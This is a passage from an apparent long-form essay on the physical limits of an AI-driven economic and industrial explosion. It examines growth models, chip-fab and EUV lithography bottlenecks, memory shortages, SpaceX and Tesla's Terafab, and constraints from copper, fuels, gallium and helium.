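If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work, raises output by less than a fifth. Automating 95% of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold, whereas Binder's argument about one task in 20, described earlier, gives a 20-fold increase.

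The two figures differ mainly because Binder lets workers change jobs. If everyone leaving the automated tasks moves to the remaining ones, 20 times as many people do that work. Jones and Tonetti's formula would then give 3.6 × 20, or about 72-fold, if labour is the only input those tasks need. Binder's 20-fold figure assumes fixed proportions. Output could therefore double more than four times even if a small set of tasks remained unautomated, provided that displaced workers could learn them.

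Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers move. In the version based on American business since 1950, growth is slow because automation is slow. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend. In a second version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and the gap is 9.5 points a year. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In newer runs, which Jones (2026) calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

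History is a weak guide to which version is closer. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than even the fast version allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

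Binder's calculation starts once automation is complete. When Jones and Tonetti also assume complete automation, output in their model becomes proportional to capital and growth explodes, so the two analyses are compatible. They differ on how long complete automation will take, and neither input-output tables nor seventy years of productivity data can settle that question.

It also matters which parts of the economy contain the tasks that are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last has much to do with building factories. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that capital can be used to make more capital rapidly even if consumer goods and services still need human labour. In one of the paper's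 examples, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate. If that fraction were a third and capital grew by 60% a year, consumption would grow by 20% a year.

If consumer services depended on people more heavily than that, GDP could grow slowly while the number of factories and chips rose very fast. A forecast of slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that computing power will grow slowly. A bottleneck in the supply chain for machines would be much more serious, because it would limit every later round of growth.

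### Slow adoption and regulation

Important technologies have usually spread over decades. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency.

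Binder replies that AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like cars or railways, since it could learn existing jobs. Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Binder's argument is convincing for office work, but robots have to be manufactured, installed and maintained, so their adoption could take longer.

But an industrial explosion doesn't require most firms to adopt robots. In the simple model above, investing 0.1% of American GDP, about $30 billion a year, is enough to double output in about twelve years, even if everyone else carries on as before. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already far above that. The model overstates how fast such a small sector would grow, because it assumes full-speed growth from the first day. A sector that size couldn't contain its own steelworks, chip factories and mines, so it would have to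 keep buying from ordinary suppliers that expand at their own pace.

Regulation could slow growth. Binder's data come from American firms that comply with present rules, so the growth rates already include the cost of compliance, but not long waits for permission. A two-year wait for a permit needn't reduce the growth rate if builders can apply two years ahead and officials handle more applications every year. But if officials approve only a fixed number of power plants a year, the number of plants rises by the same amount each year instead of compounding.

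Binder expects builders to avoid such limits by moving to a state or country without them. Moving is easier for factories, which can be built almost anywhere, than for power lines and mines. It also depends on whether the permissive places can get the machines, since governments of the countries that make them may block their export.

### How much people would consume

Growth also slows if people consume the new output instead of investing it. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Making the extra houses, cars and appliances would use steel and power that could otherwise go to new factories.

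Economic theory doesn't settle how much people would save. Trammell and Korinek point out that higher returns on capital can lead people to save more or less. Automation would also shift income from wages to capital, whose owners tend to save more than people who live on wages. Saving could therefore rise, unless most of the capital belongs to retirees who want to spend their wealth.

In Binder's 71-industry model, even an economy that consumes 80% of its output doubles its electricity supply in under six years if plants run around the clock and construction lags are ignored. The first year is the most constrained, because several industries already sell everything they can spare to consumers, and the model has no way to increase consumption of all goods at once. Binder expects people to save less if they fear they won't live to enjoy the returns.

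## Chip factories and the machines inside them

If one supply chain held back computing power while steel and machinery kept doubling, it would probably be chipmaking. The most advanced chip factories depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which depend on Carl Zeiss's mirrors. A shortage at either company might not show up in Binder's input-output tables.

### How a fab makes chips and where the time goes

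A fab builds circuits by repeating a cycle of steps. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and then with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a stencil for one layer of the circuit. Other machines wash away part of the resist, etch the film underneath and clean the wafer for the next layer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Patel says a wafer on the 3-nanometre process needs about 70 masks, 20 of which are used with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

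An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has described how long each stage of adding capacity takes:

| Stage | Typical time |
| --- | --- |
| Building a leading-edge fab | 2 to 4 years |
| Waiting for an EUV machine after ordering it | 12 to 18 months |
| Assembling the machine at ASML and setting it up in the fab | 7 to 9 months of that wait or just after it |
| Running one batch of wafers | about 3 months |
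| Raising yield on a new process | 1 to 2 years |

ASML can assemble machines while builders finish the fab, so these times partly overlap. A company that starts a new fab for a new process still waits roughly three to six years for full output. The building itself is hard to construct because tiny particles ruin chips. According to Patel, fans replace all the air in a fab every three seconds.

Yield is the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall randomly across the wafer, it is approximately

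yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres. With one fatal defect per 10 square centimetres, 42% of such chips work. Halving the defects raises this to 65%, which adds as many working chips as expanding the fab by half. But yield can't exceed 100%, so the gain comes only once.

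Engineers reduce defects by running wafers, tracing each fault to its cause and adjusting the process. The causes are hard to find because the steps interact, so a change at step 50 may produce defects at step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. A run takes three months, which would allow only four rounds of experiments a year if each had to wait for the results of the last. Engineers save time by testing many variations at once and trying out some steps separately, but they have still needed one to two years for each new leading-edge process.

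### How many gigawatts the EUV machines can support

Patel used the wafer counts for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to estimate how far EUV lithography limits AI chip production. One gigawatt of these chips requires 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

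An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it completes

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of annual output.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips and their memory, they could support 200 gigawatts of new compute a year. That figure covers only the power servers draw, so the power supply would have to be 20 to 30% larger.

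ASML's own plans are now more ambitious. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to between 105 and 110. By October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet was saying that planned supply wouldn't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to grow by more than 30% in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

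ASML could therefore reach 100 machines a year two years earlier than Patel forecast. But Patel told Dwarkesh in August that 100 was still roughly right for 2030. That estimate now looks low, unless ASML misses its targets.

Faster growth at ASML would change the limit in 2030 as follows:

| EUV machines shipped per year | Total in 2030 | Most AI compute they could support per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
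| Patel's forecast, rising to 100 in 2030 | about 700 | 200 GW |
| ASML's plans up to 2028, then 110 a year | 730–780 | 210–220 GW |
| 30% growth every year until 2030 | 840–890 | 240–250 GW |
| Doubling every year from 2027 | about 2,300 | 650 GW |

Four years of 30% growth raise the limit by only about a quarter, because most of the machines that fabs will use in 2030 already exist or are in ASML's current plans. All the totals are slightly too high, since a machine that arrives in late 2030 won't produce much until 2031.

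These figures may understate how fast the machines will become, because Patel left out improvements in speed for simplicity. EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models. The industry is also working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would shorten each exposure, and ASML sells upgrades for machines that fabs already own. If the average machine ran twice as fast by 2030, 700 of them could support 400 gigawatts a year.

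EUV machines aren't yet the tightest limit. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, which needs about 105 machines, or 35 to 42% of those in use in March. AI chip production can keep growing for several years by taking over machines that make chips for phones, computers and other products. The amount added each year would have to grow by about 60% annually to rise from 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030.

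Once AI used every machine, its growth would depend on how fast the number of machines rose. Adding 100 machines a year to a base of 700 is 14% growth. At that rate, annual output measured in gigawatts would take five years to double.

### Why the machines are slow to multiply

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Patel estimates that 3.5 EUV machines cost $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data-centre capacity they make possible each year costs about $50 billion. Dwarkesh used SemiAnalysis's model of equipment costs to estimate that about $6 billion of investment in fab equipment, buildings and clean rooms buys enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, as it roughly does now, the chips made over five years would earn a total of $1.5 trillion by the end of the fifth year. Data centres, power and AI research would take a large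 part of that, but there would still be plenty left to pay for more fabs.

EUV machines depend on parts that very few people know how to make. One of these parts is the light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. The light source releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the last one heats it until it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

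Glass absorbs light of that wavelength, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors by depositing many extremely thin layers on a curved surface, and any flaw in the layers or the curve spoils the image. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors, which comes to little more than a thousand a year, a volume closer to craft work than to mass production. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them.

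The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions while the machine scans a small section of the wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times gravity, yet successive layers of the chip have to line up within about 3 nanometres. Because errors add up, most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and rebuilds and tests it there. Its supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies.

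Many of these companies have also been reluctant to expand, because the chip industry goes through repeated booms and busts, and a supplier that doubles its factories just before a bust may not recover. Patel says this caution builds up along the supply chain. Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer chips than AI developers want, its suppliers plan for fewer still, and some plan for half. AI can't speed up the construction of a mirror factory until a company decides to build it. But the caution can fade quickly. Evertiq reports that some customers have now asked ASML about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030.

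Even after everyone agrees to expand, the delays add up. Suppose Zeiss needed two years to build new workshops and train staff. ASML and its customers would need another seven to nine months to install the extra mirrors in machines and get them running, and the first wafers would take about three more months. A decision at the start of 2027 would then raise chip output around the end of 2029.

### The memory shortage

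Memory accounts for nearly 900,000 of the 2 million EUV passes in Patel's estimate, or about five for each memory wafer. For now, though, memory makers don't have enough fabs to put machines in. They lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new fabs for three to four years. Demand grew as AI models began to reason at length, because a model has to keep more intermediate work in memory. Prices took about a year to respond, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building fabs. Patel doesn't expect significant new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

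AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor. It takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so switching to ordinary memory would produce more memory from the same wafers. Patel argues that this would waste the processors, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data. All of a processor's connections have to fit along its edge. In about 13 millimetres of edge, a stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory transfers 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory transfers at most 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, about a twentieth as much.

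Until new fabs open, AI companies can get more memory by outbidding the makers of consumer devices, which in March accounted for more than half of memory demand. Patel projected that smartphone sales, then about 1.1 billion a year, might fall to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Once AI has taken most of the memory that went to consumer devices, its supply can grow only as fast as memory fabs expand.

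Manufacturers are developing 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells so that each EUV pass produces far more bits. This could reduce the demand for EUV machines. Patel expects 3D DRAM by the end of the decade or early in the next, but manufacturers would have to refit their fabs extensively with a different mix of equipment.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer also estimated how fast chip production would grow if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all digital office work at ten times human speed. Capacity for advanced chips, meaning those made on 7-nanometre or newer processes, would grow by about 17 or 18% a year over the next two to three years instead of 14%. After three years the industry would be making 59 to 65% more advanced chips than today, compared with 48% more without AGI.

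The engineer argues that more thinking wouldn't remove most of the delay. Suppliers would still have to make precision parts for ASML. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear. Chipmakers can find out where defects occur only by processing real wafers. The engineer also thinks capable humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in a leading fab except maintenance and repairs.

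The 14% baseline looks low. Patel's count of existing machines and ASML's plans imply that the number of EUV machines will grow by 22 to 27% a year through 2028, even without AGI. Wafer output may grow more slowly because newer processes tend to need more EUV passes per wafer, although faster machines will offset some of the difference.

The engineer also guesses at the effect of AGI, assuming that growth rates would rise by 20 to 30%, and says this is based on personal experience and reading about how long fabs take. The post also gives ASML's output inconsistently, as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in two places and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure agrees with ASML's report. The quarterly figure is closer to ASML's sales of new lithography machines of all kinds, which were 67 in the first quarter of 2026.

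More importantly, the physical waits on the engineer's list add up to less than a year (a month for concrete, a few months for testing equipment and three months for a wafer run), but a new fab with a new process takes three to six years. Much of the remaining time goes to construction work, shortages of parts and skilled people, and finding the causes of defects. AGI with good robots could plausibly speed up all of these. The engineer's argument about robots mostly concerns running existing fabs, but growth depends on building new fabs and the machines inside them, which takes far more manual work.

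The estimate also covers only two to three years, which is about how long a fab takes to build, so hardly any fab that AGI started would open in time to affect it. The engineer makes a good case that chip output wouldn't surge in the first two years after AGI, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the fifth year.

The engineer names several developments that would justify a higher estimate. One is ASML increasing its output of EUV machines from about 65 a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML already plans about a third of that increase for 2028.

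### Buying more capacity in parallel

Binder's answer to long lead times is to build more capacity at once. Suppose chip output doubles every year and each fab takes two years to build. In two years, output will be four times today's, so fabs with three times today's capacity must be under construction now. An economy that spent only a few per cent of its output on chips could afford that.

This works once enough fabs are under construction, but it can't help during the first two years, because nobody will have started the fabs that would need to open then. A commenter on Binder's article doubted that any amount of spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings even if they weren't at first.

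That doubt is strongest where skills are scarce. Ten times as many mirror workshops would need ten times as many skilled mirror makers. AGI would remove this problem if it could guide robots to do the work, because every new robot could start with the skills of the first. It is unknown whether AGI could learn the craft without years of practice.

### Falling back on older processes

Chipmakers could also get around the EUV limit by making AI chips on older processes. Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing each fine pattern in several coarser passes with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, as Chinese fabs do today. ASML can build about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as its standard EUV machines. Patel also expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, but says that number is a wild guess.

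The loss in performance from using an older 7-nanometre process may look tolerable. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with a little over 1,000 trillion for its newer B100. Part of this threefold gain came from design improvements that engineers could also apply to 7-nanometre chips. Dwarkesh suggested to Patel that 7-nanometre fabs might then supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips.

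Patel thinks this could happen if the need for compute became great enough, but considers it unlikely. Large models run on many chips at once, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one of its models over 160. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and at about a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less computing on each chip, so more data has to cross the slow links, and performance falls by more than the number of operations each chip can perform. In one comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran DeepSeek and another Chinese model about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper chips, although they perform only two or three times as many operations a second.

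That comparison also undermines Patel's case. Patel acknowledges that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process. Nvidia therefore achieved the 20-fold gain without smaller transistors, mainly through better memory, networking and design. Patel says only some of these improvements would carry over to 7-nanometre chips, but superintelligent designers could probably carry over more of them than Nvidia's engineers could. Huawei has already moved from one chip to two in a single package to get more from an older process.

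Older processes could ease an EUV shortage, but they wouldn't solve the memory problem or make chip production easy to double. If all processors moved off EUV, the freed machines could make memory for a little over twice as many gigawatts. To go further, memory makers would have to return to older processes too. Chips with larger transistors also use more electricity per operation. Existing 7-nanometre fabs are busy with other products, so large growth would still require new buildings.

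### What superintelligence could shorten

Designing chips and planning fabs would speed up most, because nearly all of that work happens on computers. Yield learning could also become much quicker. If superintelligence could find the causes of defects in two rounds of experiments instead of six, at three months a round, raising yield would take six months instead of 18. Accurate simulation could cut the number of rounds further, though the Samsung engineer doubts that anyone can simulate thousands of interacting steps well enough. Even an imperfect simulation could help superintelligence choose better experiments.

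Each round could also be shorter, because wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for a free machine. Fabs already rush priority batches through, but rushing every batch would require spare machines at every step, which an industry short of machines couldn't easily provide.

The quickest way to make more chips might be to increase the output of the EUV machines that fabs already have. Raising their running time from 90% to 100% would increase output by only 11%, but better photoresist could have a larger effect. A resist that reacts to less light needs a shorter exposure, and a fab can adopt it without waiting for new machines.

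A new patterning method could remove the dependence on ASML. Several companies are developing particle accelerators that would generate EUV light or X-rays for lithography. Patel thinks these might disrupt the industry, but considers it very unlikely that a simple, easily scaled method will appear by 2030. That estimate is for an industry run by people, and superintelligence might find methods they have missed.

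Once a method works, getting it ready for mass production can still take years. ASML had EUV light working in the early 2010s, but fabs didn't use it for mass production until around 2020. ASML spent the intervening years making the machines accurate, reliable and fast enough. Superintelligence could have shortened this work by testing more versions at once, but it would still have had to build each version and run it long enough to find out what broke.

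With today's methods, the shortest possible wait for new capacity is probably about a year. Robots might build the fab in three to six months, as Binder expects for factories in general, while ASML assembled the machines for it. Setting up the machines would bring the total to seven to nine months, and producing the first wafers would take three more. This assumes that parts are in stock and that the fab copies a process that already works. According to the lag formula, cutting the wait from several years to one would increase growth more than a similar improvement in what each fab produces. A one-year wait would also allow chip output to double every year if the industry always had as much capacity under construction as in operation.

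Parts wouldn't be in stock when superintelligence arrived, so for the first year or two chip output would depend mostly on the fabs and machines companies had already ordered, and on how far superintelligence could raise their output.

### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla are trying to build chip capacity much faster than the industry usually does. Their planned Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas, would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. The Real Deal's *Aggieland gives thumbs up to Terafab tax break* (2026) reported in June that Elon Musk's companies had committed $55 billion and that the cost could reach $119 billion. According to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026), the initial investment is $16.8 billion for a factory with more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space.

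Construction of Terafab is only now beginning; Graves (2026) reported the groundbreaking on 3 December in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*. Musk hopes to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028 but puts "big error bars" on the date, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). That schedule would allow 19 to 22 months from groundbreaking, less than most companies need to build a leading-edge fab, let alone raise its yield.

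Patel thought in March that Musk could probably build the clean room in a year or two, but not develop a manufacturing process quickly, because that depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades. Hiring can bring in some of that knowledge. Zafar (2026) reported in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* that Terafab's foundry manager, Gary Jiang, spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona.

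The eventual goal is a terawatt of compute a year, 20 times what Patel expects the whole world to add in 2027. At 3.5 EUV machines and $6 billion of fab investment per gigawatt, that would take 3,500 machines and $6 trillion. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy less than 3 gigawatts of annual output, and $119 billion about 20. Musk has also spoken of making a million wafers a month. If the mix of wafers matched what Nvidia's Rubin chips need, that would be enough for about 52 gigawatts a year.

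Chips for cars and robots would have different proportions, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large. Terafab would also have to compete for EUV machines with TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers, and ASML already expects to fall short of those companies' orders in the same years.

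## Metals, minerals and fossil fuels

A terawatt of new compute a year, Terafab's eventual goal, would take more copper than the world now mines. AI training centres outside China contain about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), so a terawatt would need 39 million tonnes. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. Whether copper could limit growth depends on how much of it can be mined at an affordable cost and on how quickly new mines can open.

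Geologists use three measures of how much of a material is in the ground. Reserves are known ore that miners could extract profitably today. Copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of output. Resources also include ore that is too poor to mine at present and deposits that geologists expect to find, which brings the total for copper to 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of the Earth's crust, which is below 0.01% for copper. Most of this copper is in ordinary rock that nobody mines.

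Reserves could last longer than 43 years, because they grow when prices rise or miners drill further. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) raised its count of the copper in major deposits by 37 million tonnes in a year, more than the world mined in that time, although it listed no new major deposit for 2025. Most of the increase came from further work at existing sites.

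### Why poorer ore raises costs gradually

Copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Miners therefore dig 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, plus about 360 tonnes of waste rock at the current average of 1.8 tonnes of waste per tonne of ore. Much of the energy goes into crushing and grinding. The cost of this stage is roughly

mining cost per tonne of metal = constant / grade

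so halving the grade doubles it. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills turn rich and poor copper ore into a similar concentrate. The total therefore rises more slowly. In one study of 34 metals that Binder cites, halving the grade raised the energy needed for a tonne of metal by only about half.

The energy needed to extract scarce metals rises gradually as ore grades fall, but it may jump at very low grades. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that copper forms separate mineral grains only down to a grade of about 0.1%. Below that, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock, and refiners would have to break down the rock chemically to get them out. Estimates of the increase in energy range from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. Iron, aluminium and silicon have no such barrier because they are major ingredients of the crust.

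### How much depletion would slow growth

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more equipment miners would need per tonne of metal if the economy grew to two, five or ten times its present size and kept using metals as it does now.

| Metal | 2× economy | 5× | 10× | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | none needed |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | aluminium |
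| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | seabed deposits |
| Cobalt | 1.7× | 2.5× | 4.0× | cobalt-free batteries |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | weaker magnets |

Over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would require two to three times as much capital, and mining iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. Binder calculates that this would lower maximum growth from 0.79 to 0.77 per year, adding eight days to the doubling time. The effect is small because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and a fast-growing economy mostly uses steel. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, maximum growth would fall only to 0.75 per year.

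The tenfold column is doubtful for copper, as Binder partly concedes. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so a tenfold increase in today's stock would require another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the estimate of total resources. Much of today's copper is in homes and appliances, which a growth-oriented economy wouldn't need to multiply, but industry would probably have to start replacing copper with other materials within three or four doublings.

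Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Smelting enough to replace all of that extra copper would take about 54,000 terawatt-hours, less than two years of the world's present electricity output. The main effect of a copper shortage would therefore be higher demand for electricity.

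Dysprosium is harder to replace. It keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, which matters for compact motors such as those in robots. Ores contain it in small, fixed proportions with other rare earths, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they want and discard the rest. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

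### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike metals, which accumulate in buildings and machines, fuel can be burned only once. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and Binder estimates that a third of it, about 500 billion, went into building the capital that exists today. Another 1,500 billion barrels are recoverable. Quadrupling the capital stock would mean building three more copies of it, which would use all the recoverable oil even if nobody burned any for other purposes. Doubling the stock once would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including ordinary use.

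Gas would last longer, until the capital stock was about eight to ten times its present size. Coal wouldn't run out at any size Binder considers. But one more copy of today's capital would require 130 billion tonnes of coal, which would release about 230 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, six times what all fossil fuels now emit in a year. An economy that doubled annually would release that much in its first year and twice as much in its second.

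These limits apply to present methods. A commenter on Binder's article noted that companies already make oil from coal and gas commercially, and Binder agreed that many substitutes exist. These substitutes cost more, however. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, maximum growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year, ten times the loss from metals. Fuel depletion is therefore a more serious problem than metal depletion, and the usual answer is to replace fuel with electricity.

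### Elements that large-scale solar power would use up

Binder also designed a lightweight solar power system for rapid growth and calculated which elements it would need. It uses perovskite cells, a thin-film type that nobody yet makes at large scale. The masses below are in millions of tonnes, and the last column is reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt. For comparison, the world's total energy use today is about 18 terawatts.

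| Element | Needed for 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Known resources | Reserves run out at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.2 | no figure | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |

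Caesium and iodine for solar cells would run short after about two doublings of today's energy supply. Industrial plants could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Only the cells' light-absorbing layer uses caesium, and Binder expects caesium-free designs to work. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but they take much longer to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

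Tin would become scarce somewhere below 1,000 terawatts, and Binder doesn't name a substitute. Nickel reserves would run out at about the same point, which Binder doesn't discuss. Binder expects copper to become a problem only once panels cover most of the land. Full coverage would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, so this is right only if miners find and extract nearly all the undiscovered copper. Known resources alone would run out at about 1,700 terawatts.

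The table also leaves out replacement. Binder's panels last one year, so a very large system would have to recycle almost all of its scarce elements every year.

The commenter who mentioned making oil from coal and gas also asked about gold and silver, which electronics makers use for contacts and wiring. By the commenter's rough estimate, extracting today's production of both from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. But miners would need common rock only after the richer ores ran out. Electronics uses roughly 300 tonnes of gold a year, far less than miners produce, and people hold over 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. If electronics makers took all of that and their use doubled every year, it would last about nine years, by which time they would have had strong reasons to find alternatives. Chipmakers have already switched many connections from gold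 to copper.

### What data centres and chip factories need

At 39,000 tonnes per gigawatt, the 50 gigawatts Patel expects in 2027 would need about 2 million tonnes of copper, or 7% of the 28 million tonnes the world used in 2025. The 70 to 80 gigawatts Patel expects in 2028 would need 2.7 to 3.1 million tonnes. S&P Global's central forecast for data centres is lower than that even in 2040, at 2.5 million tonnes, because it assumed they would add no more than 30 gigawatts a year through 2030.

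The copper content per megawatt is uncertain. S&P Global's estimate includes duplicate backup equipment, and mining companies, metal traders and Google supported its study. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would need 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. That is less than a third of S&P Global's figure for the same year.

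On either estimate, AI companies could outbid other buyers for a long time. A 230-megawatt training centre costing $3 billion contains about $115 million of copper at December 2025 prices. If the copper price tripled, the centre would cost 8% more.

Some chip materials come from very few places. Gallium is used in power electronics and in the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet, puts world output in 2025 at 900 tonnes, 99% of it from China. Data centres could need up to 10% of the present gallium supply by 2030, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

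Miners already dig up far more gallium than refiners recover. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 450 million tonnes mined each year contain some 22,000 tonnes. Refiners recover about 4% of that. They have little reason to recover more because gallium is a by-product, and selling a few extra tonnes doesn't justify expanding an aluminium refinery. Superintelligence could plan the extra recovery plants, but either someone would have to build them outside China or China would have to remain willing to export. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and in November 2025 suspended the ban for a year.

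Germanium, which is used in the glass of optical fibres, is a by-product of zinc and coal. Tolcin (2026) reports in *Germanium* that China's germanium exports fell by four-fifths between the first nine months of 2023 and the same months of 2025. The average price tripled over those two years.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and to keep air out of their equipment. The world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of it in Qatar (Goodin, 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). Identified resources of about 40 billion cubic metres would last two centuries at that rate, or about eight years if use doubled every year. More fabs could capture and reuse their helium, as some users already do.

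The Iran War showed in 2026 how concentrated the world's helium supply is. About 30% of it has been cut off since the war began (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). Taiwan was vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July the United States had become the largest helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Buyers could switch quickly because other plants already existed. The USGS expects world capacity for both helium and gallium to stay flat until 2029.

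The supply of high-purity quartz is similarly vulnerable. Crystal growers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and much of the purest quartz comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene briefly shut those mines in 2024. Manufacturers can purify other quartz or make synthetic silica, but both options cost more and need new plants.

### How long it takes to open a mine

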